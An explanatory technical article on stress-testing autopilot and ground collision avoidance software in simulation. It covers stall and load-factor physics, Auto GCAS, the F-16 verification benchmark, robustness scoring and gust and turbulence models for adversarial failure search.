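# Stress-testing autonomous flight control with learned disturbance models: finding ground-collision and stall failures

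## How autopilots are kept out of stalls and away from the ground

Stress testing flight control software means searching, usually in simulation, for conditions under which the software fails to keep an aircraft from crashing or leaving controlled flight. The software may be an autopilot that flies the aircraft by itself, or it may correct the pilot's commands before they reach the control surfaces. Engineers call the controller and the simulated aircraft together the system under test. A disturbance is anything they vary to provoke a failure, such as a gust, a sensor error, a pilot command, or a wrong aerodynamic coefficient. For about a decade, researchers have been training algorithms to pick the disturbances. Much of that work concerns stalls and collisions with the ground, and many aircraft already have automatic protections against one or both.

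### Lift, stall and load factor

A wing makes lift by turning air downwards. The amount is

L = ½ρV²S·C_L

where ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient, which depends mostly on the angle of attack. That is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, not between the nose and the horizon, so an aircraft can stall while pointing at the ground if the pilot pulls hard enough. C_L climbs almost in a straight line with angle of attack up to a critical value, around 15 degrees for a typical light aircraft. Past that value the air stops following the upper surface of the wing, lift falls and drag rises. This is the stall. The cure is to lower the angle of attack, which normally means pushing the nose down and giving up height.

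Load factor, n, is lift divided by weight, expressed in g. Level flight takes 1 g, and a level turn at 60 degrees of bank takes 2 g. Since lift grows with the square of speed, the slowest speed at which a wing can supply n g is √n times its stall speed in level flight. An aircraft with a level stall speed of 60 metres per second will therefore stall at about 134 metres per second in a 5 g pull. At higher speeds the wing can produce more than 5 g, until the load factor is limited by what the airframe or the pilot's body can withstand.

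Limits of this kind define the flight envelope, the range of speed, angle of attack, load factor and attitude within which the aircraft can fly safely. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) note in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* that an aircraft outside this envelope risks stall, structural overload and loss of control.

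Load factor also sets the price of getting out of a dive. An aircraft that holds speed V and load factor n, starting from a dive angle γ, loses

Δh = (V²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

of height before it is level. At 250 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull costs about 450 metres. A 4 g pull costs about 590, and half a second of hesitation beforehand adds nearly 90 to either figure.

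### Inner loop, outer loop and envelope protection

Flight control software usually has layers. Many times a second, the inner loop compares measured quantities, such as the rate at which the nose is rising, with their commanded values and moves the elevators, ailerons and rudder to reduce the difference. The outer loop runs more slowly and chooses the manoeuvre, such as holding an altitude, turning to a heading, or levelling the wings and pulling up. It moves the control surfaces only through commands to the inner loop.

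Envelope protection is control software that limits or overrides commands that would take the aircraft outside its flight envelope. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) presents a complete three-layer control system for a simulated F-16. The outer layer monitors the ground and issues an avoidance command. A protection layer checks that command against limits on angle of attack, load factor and bank. A rate controller then converts the limited command into movements of five control surfaces.

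The simplest protection is clipping. If the pilot commands 9 g and the limit is 7 g, the software passes on 7 g. Autenrieb and colleagues point out that clipping ignores how the aircraft and its controller respond over time. An aircraft commanded to go exactly to the limit may overshoot it, and a gust adds load beyond what was commanded.

A more careful method uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the envelope and zero on its edge. For angle of attack, h can be the margin that remains, α_max − α. The software then permits only commands that satisfy

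dh/dt ≥ −κh

with κ a positive constant, so the aircraft may approach the limit quickly from far away but only slowly once it is near. In simulations of a missile, Autenrieb and colleagues applied the rule to the commanded angle of attack and left the underlying controller alone, and the missile stayed within its limits through aggressive manoeuvres. The mathematical guarantee is about a model, though. It carries over to a real vehicle only as far as the model does.

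In practice the protections divide up the envelope between them:

- Angle-of-attack protection cuts back nose-up commands as the wing nears its stall.
- Load-factor protection caps the g that a command can produce. At a given speed load factor is close to a straight-line function of angle of attack, so designers can rewrite a g limit as an angle-of-attack limit that changes with speed.
- Speed protection raises the nose or reduces thrust when the aircraft goes too fast, and adds thrust or lowers the nose when it goes too slow.

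Manufacturers disagree about whether pilots should be able to override the limits. Airbus fly-by-wire airliners have hard limits. In normal operation, a pilot can pull the stick all the way back and the aircraft will go to its maximum permitted angle of attack or load factor and no further. On the Boeing 777, the control column gets heavier near the limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it. A hard limit helps a crew trying to avoid a mountainside, because they can pull fully back without worrying about a stall. But it can be dangerous when the sensor is wrong. In October 2008, false angle-of-attack readings led the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to pitch the nose down in cruise, and more than a hundred people were hurt.

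### Automatic ground collision avoidance

A working aircraft can stay inside its flight envelope and still hit the ground, which accident investigators call controlled flight into terrain. Air Force Magazine attributed 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes, which often happened because the pilot was disoriented or had passed out. A ground collision avoidance system (GCAS) detects the coming impact and flies the recovery automatically. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory spent nearly three decades on Auto GCAS, the version in US fighters. The Air Force began fitting it to its later-model F-16s in September 2014 and, according to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019), to F-35As in July 2019.

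Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain elevation, and in flight the navigation system locates the aircraft on it. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (2009), by NASA's project manager Skoog, describes how the software then scans the ground ahead. It collects the elevation points inside a fan or circle, sorts them into bins by distance and keeps the highest point in each bin. This produces a two-dimensional profile of height against distance. The profile takes little computation to check, and it is conservative because a peak off to one side is treated as if it were straight ahead.

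Next the software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. In this prediction, the aircraft continues as before for a short delay, then makes the roll to wings-level and the 5 g pull, then climbs straight. The software uses the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust to make the prediction.

According to *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012), the autopilot begins its recovery the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft abruptly upright and pulls a nominal 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

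Designers measure how late the recovery starts by "available reaction time", which is how much longer it could be delayed and still succeed. Skoog preferred this measure to distance because it already accounts for speed, dive angle and what the aircraft can do. Air Force Magazine reported that test pilots flying at the ground did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds, so the team set the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. In the 45-degree dive above, the aircraft loses 44 metres of height in a quarter of a second.

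Before it takes over, the system sounds a warning and shows converging chevrons on the pilot's head-up display. NASA describes a system that then locks the controls and returns them once the aircraft has cleared the terrain, while Fabara writes that the pilot can end the recovery at any time. The first save fits Fabara's account better, because the pilot also pulled up, reached 7 g, and bottomed out roughly 1,300 feet higher than the automatic recovery would have.

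Other pilots could not help with the recovery. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g in May 2016. The instructor, in another jet, could only call "recover" over the radio while the student's F-16 dived, rolled itself upright and pulled up. Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* quotes the student, who remembered starting the turn and then waking to the instructor's voice.

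The latest dated official count is from 2022, when the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) repeats that figure. Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots saved along with the 12 F-16s.

The F-22 cases are less certain. The Air Force Safety Center counts three, but Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reported that Lockheed Martin accepted only one, following a separate Defense Department review. The F-22 does not scan terrain. Its pilot sets a minimum altitude, so it is harder to establish whether an aircraft that dropped below it would have crashed. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot flew the recovery. The Navy's Super Hornets and Growlers, whose present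 equipment only warns the pilot, are next to get Auto GCAS, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026).

### Why designers fear needless activations

The system waits until the last quarter-second to act because early warnings had not worked. Engineers had put six different warning systems on the F-16 without changing its accident rate per flight hour. Pilots who were unconscious could not act on a warning, and the others got so many warnings too early that they ignored them or switched the equipment off.

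Auto GCAS has three requirements, in strict order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Shapiro explains that the first means the system must not throw the aircraft out of controlled flight or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. The second means it must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets and hold close formation. The order makes sense because an unexpected 5 g pull in close formation could endanger nearby aircraft, and a squadron may turn the system off if it interferes with flying.

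Altunkaya and Özkol define mathematically when a recovery is free of "nuisance", the field's word for needless intervention. The aircraft's closest approach to the ground must exactly equal a preset buffer, and at least one control must be at its permitted maximum until that point. Taken literally, this definition treats any clearance beyond the buffer as a flaw in the design.

It is hard to make a ground collision avoidance system (GCAS) prevent crashes without interrupting safe flights. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluated a NASA-designed GCAS tuned for a light aircraft. The system prevented 98.5 percent of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. On recorded tracks from over 8,000 real flights, however, it would have intervened unnecessarily in more than 30 percent, especially around airports, where pilots descend to land. Triggering later would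 reduce these unnecessary interventions but would also prevent fewer collisions.

A good GCAS therefore has thin margins by design, so small errors matter. An altitude reading 50 metres too high would use up the whole quarter-second margin in the dive above, and so might an aircraft heavier than the model assumes. Below √5 times the stall speed, the wing cannot deliver 5 g, and correctly working envelope protection will limit the aircraft to a gentler pull. If the predicted path does not allow for that limit, the recovery starts too late.

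### Why random simulation seldom meets a rare failure

The usual way to look for such cases is Monte Carlo simulation, which involves drawing the conditions at random, flying the simulated aircraft and counting the crashes. Altunkaya and Özkol ran 850 random dives, and their system recovered from 849. That is a good result, but one failure in 850 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate anywhere between about 1 in 150 and 1 in 34,000. A single crash also gives little idea of what other kinds there might be.

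Flight tests also leave the failure rate uncertain. Shapiro counts 1,670 automatic recoveries in the F-16 programme without a failure. Even if those had been a random sample of operational flying, they could not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 560. The tests were not a random sample, for good safety reasons. Over smooth terrain, Skoog's test plan began with at least four seconds of available reaction time and went no lower than 1.5 seconds.

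To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure of probability p at least once, a tester needs about 3/p runs. For a one-in-a-million failure, that is three million runs, which take five weeks at one second each. For a one-in-a-billion failure, the scale certification rules use for catastrophic failures, it is three billion runs, which take 95 years. Many failures also need several things to go wrong in order. If a crash requires ten successive gusts, each from the worst tenth of its range, independent random draws will produce it once in ten billion flights.

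A learned stress test instead trains an algorithm on the outcomes of earlier simulated flights, so that later flights meet disturbances more likely to cause a stall, an overload or a crash. For example, in *Counter Optimization-Based Testing of Flight Envelope Protections*, Braun, Steffensen and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to combine pilot stick commands with vertical gusts at each step, to push a simulated turboprop to the highest load factor possible despite its envelope protection.

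## How a ground collision or a stall is defined and measured in simulation

Testers give each simulated flight a number, its robustness, which measures how far the flight stayed from failure. A flight that cleared the ground by 20 feet gets a lower number than one that cleared it by 400. A search algorithm that learns from earlier flights can then look for disturbances like those in the closer call. Pass/fail results alone wouldn't guide the search if the first 10,000 flights all ended safely.

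### From a flight to a number

Many testers first write the safety requirement, such as "altitude is always above zero", in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe a recursive set of rules for converting such a formula into a number in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. "Always" becomes the lowest value over the flight, "eventually" becomes the highest, and "and" becomes the lower of the two values it joins. A positive result means the flight met the requirement with room to spare, and a negative result gives the size of the violation.

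Applied to flight control, the rules give these measures, each taken at the worst moment t of the flight:

- Ground collision: ρ = min h(t), the lowest height above the terrain.
- Stall: ρ = min [α_crit − α(t)], the smallest margin between the angle of attack and its critical value.
- Overload: ρ = min [n_max − n(t)], the smallest margin to the load-factor limit. If there is a lower limit too, ρ is the smaller of the two margins.

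Suppose an aircraft pulls out of a dive 120 feet above the ground. Its angle of attack peaks at 22 degrees against a critical value of 25, and its load factor peaks at 5.5 g against a limit of 9. The flight's robustness is 120 feet for collision, 3 degrees for stall and 3.5 g for overload.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) counts a flight as a failure when its robustness is at or below a chosen threshold, which need not be zero. A cautious tester could set it above zero to also count a pass 50 feet above the ground as a failure. Other studies reverse the sign, so higher numbers are worse.

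Average robustness can hide failures. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, trained a neural network to work the throttle of a simulated F-16 and scored it on how closely it held the commanded airspeed. In one stress test, the airspeed had to stay within 3 percent of the command for the last six seconds. Two safety filters were compared over 20 flights each, and the one with the slightly higher average robustness (0.021 against 0.020) had the only failure. One failure is not enough to rank the filters, but it shows why testers should count failures as well as report the mean.

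### How the choice of measure steers the search

Lowest altitude is the natural measure of how close a flight came to a ground collision, but it omits almost everything else about the flight. Two aircraft that both descend to a minimum of 100 feet get the same score, even if one had its wings level and the other was upside down. A search guided by altitude alone would not favor variations of the second flight over variations of the first, although a small additional disturbance might well have caused the second aircraft to crash.

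Crashes can also tie. If the simulation stops at ground contact, every crash scores zero, whether the aircraft scraped its tail or dived vertically. Letting the simulated aircraft continue below ground level separates these cases, because the negative altitude then measures how much more height the recovery needed.

A single requirement covering both stall and ground collision has to combine margins measured in different units. If a flight clears the ground by 300 feet and stays 10 degrees below the angle-of-attack limit, the rule for "and" keeps the smaller number, 10. The search then tries to reduce only the angle-of-attack margin and ignores altitude until the aircraft is within 10 feet of the ground. If the tester adds the two margins instead, altitude makes up most of the total. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large numerical values can dominate robustness in this way.

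Testers usually divide each margin by a typical range. With ranges of 600 feet and 25 degrees, the margins in this example become 0.5 and 0.4, and the search can work on both. But the tester may not know the ranges beforehand, and choosing them means deciding how many feet count as much as one degree. Other methods keep the margins separate. Corso and colleagues describe one that scores each variable on its own and picks which to reduce next with a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and gradually favours the more successful ones. ForeSee, a tool in Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues' *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (2026), searches over the parts of the requirement and then tries to violate the part it has selected. Running separate searches for stalls and collisions is cruder, but it avoids having to put feet and degrees on a common scale.

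An adversary, a learned policy that chooses disturbances step by step, may make 200 choices before it receives a single robustness value at the end of the flight. Training then has to identify which choices affected that value. CRLFal, another tool in the same competition, gives the adversary feedback during the flight by scoring each step on how much the behaviour at that moment contributes to breaking the requirement.

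### The F-16 benchmark

Researchers who test ground collision avoidance often use the same public simulation of an F-16. Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues (2018) published it with *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers*, in both MATLAB and Python. The group came from the Air Force Research Laboratory and a company called Safe Sky Analytics. Their simulation tracks 16 variables:

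| Group | Variables |
|---|---|
| Motion through the air | Airspeed, angle of attack, angle of sideslip |
| Orientation | Roll, pitch, yaw |
| Rotation | Roll rate, pitch rate, yaw rate |
| Position | Distance north, distance east, altitude |
| Engine | Power, which lags behind the throttle |
| Controller memory | Accumulated errors in upward acceleration, in roll rate, and in the sum of sideways acceleration and yaw rate |

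The forces on the aircraft come from wind-tunnel measurements at different angles of attack and sideslip. The user can either interpolate between entries in look-up tables or use a smoother polynomial fitted to the same tables. The simulation assumes a flat Earth, with the ground at zero altitude everywhere.

The inner loop tracks a commanded upward acceleration and roll rate with linear-quadratic regulators, a standard design that balances tracking error against control effort. Heidlauf and colleagues tuned these regulators around a single flight condition. Designers commonly tune a controller for many speeds and altitudes and blend the settings in flight, but the benchmark omits this for simplicity, so some failures far from the tuned condition may come from the omission. The benchmark also has no sensor or actuator models, so anyone testing the effect of sensor errors must add a sensor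 model.

To recover the aircraft, the outer loop waits briefly, rolls the wings level, pulls 5 g until the nose is above the horizon, and then hands control back to the pilot. The benchmark has no terrain map, and its published recovery logic omits the calculation that decides when a real system should step in. Heidlauf and colleagues leave it as a further challenge to find the boundary between states from which the recovery works and states from which it is too late. The benchmark therefore tests whether a recovery succeeds once it has begun, but not whether a quarter-second trigger margin like that of Auto GCAS is wide enough.

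To pass, the aircraft must stay at or above zero altitude, and several variables must stay within the range where the model is valid. A separate requirement is that the load factor stay between −2 and 9 g. Outside this range, the airframe may need a long inspection. The pilot also risks blacking out above 9 g, or excessive blood pressure in the eyes and brain below −2 g. Heidlauf and colleagues show a violation in a simpler version of the model that moves only up and down. When an altitude-hold controller is given a target too far from the current altitude, it pushes the nose over so hard that the load factor falls below −2 g within half a second.

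The 16-variable problem has 26 test cases. Unless a case changes them, the later ones start at 3,600 feet and 540 feet per second, banked 45 degrees, with the nose 72 degrees below the horizon:

| Case | What varies |
|---|---|
| 3Q | Altitude from 3,600 to 3,700 feet; centre of gravity by ±5% |
| 3R | As 3Q, with roll from 0 to 45 degrees |
| 3S | As 3R, with pitch from 72 to 108 degrees nose-down |
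| 3T | As 3S, with centre of gravity by ±25% |
| 3U | Centre of gravity by ±5%; all six force and moment coefficients by ±40% |
| 3V, 3W | 3U combined with 3R, and 3U combined with 3S |
| 3X, 3Y | All six coefficients by ±40%, and by ±45% |
| 3Z | The three moment coefficients by ±55% |

The coefficients vary because the tables are approximations and the aircraft may carry different loads. To confirm that the aircraft can recover, an analyst must show that the recovery works for every combination of coefficients in the range. Simulation cannot prove this, though it can find a combination for which the recovery fails.

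Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, note that the supplied controller cannot keep the aircraft safe over the whole intended range. The version in the annual competition requires only that altitude stay above zero for 15 seconds, and it varies only the starting roll, pitch and yaw. Even so, Khandait and colleagues list four methods that found a crash in all ten of their trials, after an average of between 46 and 389 simulations. The starting attitude is enough to produce these crashes without a gust or sensor error. One entrant, ATheNA, bases half its score on altitude and half on a hand-written rule that favours more initial roll and a steeper dive. The rule steers the search towards crashes an engineer would expect, so it is a sensible way to find a crash quickly but is poorly suited to finding surprising ones.

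A crash in the benchmark is a failure of a simplified academic controller and is not evidence about the aircraft in service. Heidlauf and colleagues state in a footnote that their code and recovery logic are "in no way connected" to the code or methodology of the real system.

### How much delay a pull-up can absorb

Delecki and colleagues start their F-16 tests at 600 feet, with the nose 30 degrees below the horizon and 20 degrees of roll. A short calculation shows how little height this leaves for recovery. It assumes that the aircraft holds the benchmark's usual 540 feet per second, descends along the line of its nose, already has its wings level, and immediately reaches a total load factor of 5.

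One of those 5 g offsets gravity, which leaves about 4 g to curve the path upwards. The path is then close to a circle of radius

r = V²/((n − 1)g) = 540²/(4 × 32.2) ≈ 2,260 feet

and the height lost before the aircraft is level is

Δh = r(1 − cos 30°) ≈ 300 feet.

That leaves 300 feet. Before the pull begins, the aircraft sinks at 540 × sin 30° = 270 feet per second, so a delay of about 1.1 seconds uses up those 300 feet.

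The permissible delay is sensitive to the assumptions. If the angle of attack is 2 degrees, an aircraft with its nose 30 degrees down is descending at 32 degrees, and the delay drops to about 0.9 seconds. If "5 g" means 5 g on top of gravity, for a total load factor of 6, the aircraft loses about 240 feet in the pull-up and the delay can be 1.3 seconds. A real aircraft also takes time to build up its load factor, which has much the same effect as starting the pull-up late.

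The 1.1 seconds must also cover the benchmark's built-in delay and the roll to wings-level. The roll is a weak point because the controller will not pull up until it measures the wings as level. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, ran a similar test from 578 feet, 27 degrees nose-down and 22 degrees of roll, which allows about 1.35 seconds under the same assumptions. Their algorithm learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, so the controller pulled up late and more flights hit the ground.

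Recovering from a steeper dive takes far more height. At a constant 540 feet per second, a 5 g recovery from 72 degrees takes around 1,450 feet, which leaves a comfortable margin from 3,600 feet. From 108 degrees, the extreme of case 3S, the aircraft must first pull back through the vertical, and the recovery takes almost 2,600 feet. The true figures are probably higher, since an aircraft pointing nearly straight down gains speed.

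### Why avoiding the ground brings a stall closer

A designer who wants more time can make the aircraft pull harder. For the dive from 600 feet, the circular approximation gives:

| Load factor (g) | Height lost (feet) | Delay that uses up the rest (seconds) | Stall speed, as a multiple of that in level flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 405 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 304 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 243 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
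| 7 | 202 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 152 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

The benefit shrinks as the pull gets harder. Going from 4 to 5 g saves 100 feet, but saving another 100 feet takes 2 g more. Each extra g also raises the angle of attack and the stall speed. An aircraft flying at 540 feet per second needs a level-flight stall speed below about 240 feet per second to pull 5 g, and below 180 to pull 9 g.

Drag makes this worse because a wing at a high angle of attack slows the aircraft, and a slower aircraft needs a higher angle of attack for the same load factor. If the aircraft slows from 540 to 480 feet per second during a 5 g pull, the wing needs a 27 percent higher lift coefficient to hold 5 g.

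If the wing stalls and the pull drops from 5 g to 3 g at the start, the recovery needs about 600 feet instead of 300, so an aircraft that began at 600 feet has no height to spare. Angle-of-attack protection would prevent the stall, but the gentler pull it allows also takes more height. Near the ground and at low speed, a disturbance that shrinks one margin can therefore cause either a stall or a ground collision, depending on how the designer has set the protection.

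It is useful to score both ground collision and stall because a tester who measures only altitude may conclude that a harder pull is always safer. A repair algorithm that uses the same score will tend to increase the pull until it causes a failure the score doesn't measure, such as a stall.

### Stalls that go unreported

Many F-16 studies check only for ground collisions. The competition requires altitude to stay above zero. Delecki and colleagues describe the F-16 failures only as ground collisions in their work on failure probability, and their diffusion study gives no stall criterion for the aircraft either.

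Dawson and Fan do include angle of attack, but with very little weight. Their cost, in which higher is worse, is

J = [200 − min h]₊/10 + average of (φ/π)² + (θ/π)² + (α/π)² + (β/π)²

where h is altitude in feet, φ is roll, θ is pitch, α is angle of attack and β is sideslip, with the average taken over the flight. The bracket with the plus sign keeps positive values and flattens negative ones. In their experience, a cost of 15 or more means that the aircraft has crashed, although by the formula a pass at 50 feet would already reach 15.

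Below 200 feet, each foot of altitude lost adds 0.1 to the cost. Flying the whole time at an angle of attack of 45 degrees, far beyond any normal flying, would add only 0.06, about as much as lowering the flight path by eight inches. Above 200 feet, the altitude term is almost constant, so the search is guided mostly by the small attitude terms. These terms give a steep bank much more weight than a stall, since a 90-degree bank held throughout the flight adds 0.25.

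Dawson and Fan also stop a run early if angle of attack leaves the range from −10 to 45 degrees, or if sideslip exceeds 30 degrees. This is reasonable because their aerodynamic model is not accurate outside those limits, and aerodynamic models are generally less trustworthy beyond the stall. However, the published cost has no penalty for leaving the model's range. If the aircraft departs from controlled flight at 1,000 feet and the run stops there, its lowest recorded altitude is 1,000 feet, so the flight scores far below 15, much like a successful recovery.

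Stalls within the permitted range of angles of attack can also go undetected. A real F-16's flight control system normally limits the angle of attack to about 25 degrees, but the permitted range extends 20 degrees further, so a simulated aircraft could be in serious trouble there without ending the run. If it then regains control or is still falling when time runs out, a test that checks only for ground collisions counts the run as a pass. For example, an aircraft sinking at 200 feet per second from 3,600 feet takes 18 seconds to reach the ground, but Dawson and Fan's simulations and the competition's all end after 15.

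A score based only on ground collisions misses stalls that happen too high for the aircraft to crash within the time limit. The simulation already calculates angle of attack at every step, so testers could record its peak for each flight with little extra work. They could then count runs that leave the model's range separately from passes and crashes.

### Tests that score stall or overload directly

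Heidlauf and colleagues, with their load-factor limit, and Braun and colleagues, in their turboprop tests, both treat overload itself as a failure. Direct tests of stall are harder to find. The clearest is in *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, which Antonakis and Kraïem presented in May 2026. They work at ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, and used its simulator of an aerobatic aircraft, which models flight well beyond the stall.

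A person flew the simulator and deliberately provoked departures (losses of controlled flight). The first recordings, about six minutes long in total, contained angles of attack above 100 degrees and rotation rates above 200 degrees per second. Antonakis and Kraïem used these to train a neural network to predict the aircraft's motion. They then built a protection system that predicts the motion four seconds ahead and adjusts the pilot's commands ten times a second. The system steers away from states where the network's predictions become uncertain and has no preset limit on angle of attack.

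They tested it on further recordings and reported four. In the first, the pilot flew gently, and the protection barely changed the commands. The other three ended in stalls without protection:

- The pilot pulled the nose up into a stall while making aggressive aileron inputs and pulses of rudder.
- The pilot pulled up and applied rudder before the stall, so that the aircraft departed while slipping to one side.
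- The pilot pulled up and applied the opposite rudder after the stall had begun.

The angle of attack reached as much as 50 degrees without protection. With protection, angle of attack and sideslip both stayed within 15 degrees, which Antonakis and Kraïem treat as the stall-free region. Relative to that boundary, robustness is −35 degrees for the worst unprotected flight and positive for every protected flight. A score based on altitude would not have shown this difference unless the aircraft had also hit the ground.

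The rudder and aileron inputs matter because a test that varies only the elevator could miss these asymmetric departures. The simulator's behaviour near the stall was also very sensitive to how the aircraft entered it, so similar inputs could lead to quite different motions. This makes the search harder, because a slightly larger disturbance need not produce a slightly worse score. Since a human pilot was trying to cause the departures, three recordings are little evidence of how small an input would have been enough, or of whether another combination of controls would have defeated the protection.

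## How gusts, sensor errors and model errors are represented and learned

A robustness score ranks flights by how close they came to failure, regardless of how likely the disturbances were. A crash caused by a 90-degree roll sensor error at the worst moment can score the same as a crash in ordinary turbulence. To tell them apart, a tester needs a disturbance model, which is a probability distribution over the disturbances an aircraft meets in operation.

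### Two meanings of "learned"

Researchers call two different kinds of model "learned". One is a disturbance model fitted to records of real gusts or sensor errors. The other is an adversary or a failure sampler (now often a diffusion model, the kind used in image generators) trained to cause failures. Training on simulated crashes gives this second kind of model information about the controller, but none about real weather.

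In their work on failure probability, Delecki and colleagues use separate symbols for the disturbance model and the adversary. The disturbance model, d(x | s), gives the probability of disturbance x when the aircraft is in state s, and testers typically build it from real-world data or expert knowledge. The adversary, q(x | s), gives the probability that it chooses x in the same state. Training starts with q as a copy of d and changes only q. If a certain roll error is 50 times as likely under q as under d, a crash that includes this error counts for a fiftieth as much in the final estimate.

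The disturbance model determines which failures are credible, and the adversary finds them. The search can't produce this model, so it has to be supplied as an input. The diffusion sampler of Delecki and colleagues needs one, and Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, also had to supply one when they used a diffusion sampler and an adversary to test the software of a commercial self-driving truck.

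The assumed spread of sensor errors can greatly change how likely a crash appears. Suppose a crash requires the measured roll angle to be wrong by 2 degrees for 20 steps in a row. If the tester assumes independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree, that sequence has e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, times the probability density of a sequence with no error. If the tester assumes a standard deviation of 2 degrees for the same aircraft, controller and crash, the factor is e⁻¹⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

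### Gusts and turbulence

A vertical gust changes the direction from which the air meets the wing. Simulators therefore subtract the wind's velocity from the aircraft's before they calculate angle of attack, as Iscan and Temiz (2026), in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning*, do for a small unmanned aircraft. If air rising at speed w meets an aircraft with airspeed V, the angle of attack increases by

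Δα = arctan(w/V)

At an airspeed of 100 metres per second, air rising at 10 metres per second adds arctan(0.1), or about 5.7 degrees, to the angle of attack. At 50 metres per second, the same gust adds 11.3 degrees. At 540 feet per second, the usual speed in the F-16 benchmark, it adds 3.5 degrees. That is enough to stall an aircraft pulling out of a dive at an angle of attack of 22 degrees if its critical angle is 25 degrees. The increase comes before the aircraft or its autopilot has time to respond.

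The simplest model is a single smooth gust with a "one-minus-cosine" shape. The formula in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.341 Gust and turbulence loads* (2014), the US rule for large aeroplanes, is

U(s) = (U_ds/2) · [1 − cos(πs/H)], for 0 ≤ s ≤ 2H

where s is the distance flown into the gust, H is the distance to its peak and U_ds is its peak speed. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 25.341 Gust and turbulence loads*, tells engineers to try enough values of H between 30 and 350 feet to find the worst one for each load. It sets a reference speed of 56 feet per second at sea level, falling to 44 at 15,000 feet, and half as much at the aircraft's design dive speed. An aircraft flying at 540 feet per second crosses the shortest of these gusts in about a tenth of a second and the longest in 1.3 seconds.

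The rule is for sizing the structure and assumes level flight, which is very different from a 5 g recovery near the ground. It also doesn't include how often each gust occurs. A tester can use the gust shape to look for failures, but must add a distribution of sizes, lengths and timings before calling any failure likely.

Continuous turbulence models do come with probabilities. The two standard ones, Dryden and von Kármán, specify how much of the wind's variation comes from long gusts and how much from short ones. For the component along the flight path, the formulas are

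Dryden: Φ(Ω) = σ² · (2L/π) / [1 + (LΩ)²]

von Kármán: Φ(Ω) = σ² · (2L/π) / [1 + (1.339 LΩ)²]^(5/6)

Here Ω is spatial frequency, which is high for short gusts, and σ is the root-mean-square gust speed. The length L is roughly how far an aircraft flies before the wind is only weakly correlated with its earlier value. For short gusts, the Dryden formula falls off as Ω⁻² and the von Kármán formula as Ω^(−5/3). *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (Huang, 2026) describes the von Kármán falloff as physically correct.

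Simulator engineers often prefer Dryden anyway, because they can generate it by passing random numbers through a simple filter, as Madden, in *Verifying Implementation of the Dryden Turbulence Model and MIL-F-8785 Gust Gradient*, explains. For the component along the flight path, the filter is equivalent to

u_(k+1) = a·u_k + σ·√(1 − a²)·ε_k, with a = e^(−VΔt/L)

where ε_k is a new independent Gaussian number at each step of length Δt. Madden takes L as 1,750 feet well above the ground. At 540 feet per second, the gusts then stay correlated for about L/V = 3.2 seconds. With 20 steps a second, a is 0.985, so each gust is nearly a copy of the one before.

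Closer to the ground, the vertical length scale shrinks to the aircraft's height above it. At 200 feet, vertical gusts are correlated for 0.4 seconds at that speed and are about half as strong as horizontal ones. Two later military standards define a low-altitude model below 1,000 feet and a free-air model above 2,000 feet, but no model for the range between. An aircraft that starts its dive above 2,000 feet and recovers at a few hundred feet passes through this gap. Madden's group, at NASA's Langley Research Center, used an older standard without the gap.

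The group also found an error in its code, which had treated one term of the filter as constant although it depends on speed and length scale. The error makes no difference in steady flight but would matter in a dive, where speed and length scale change quickly.

Even a correct implementation omits some features of real turbulence. Huang points out that both models are Gaussian and stationary, meaning that their statistics don't change over time, and contain no organised structures such as vortices or gust fronts. MathWorks' *Dryden Wind Turbulence Model (Continuous)*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, adds that the model is valid only when the aircraft is moving much faster than the wind, and that it describes an average of conditions. Average conditions don't represent those a fighter meets when flying low behind a ridge in a strong wind.

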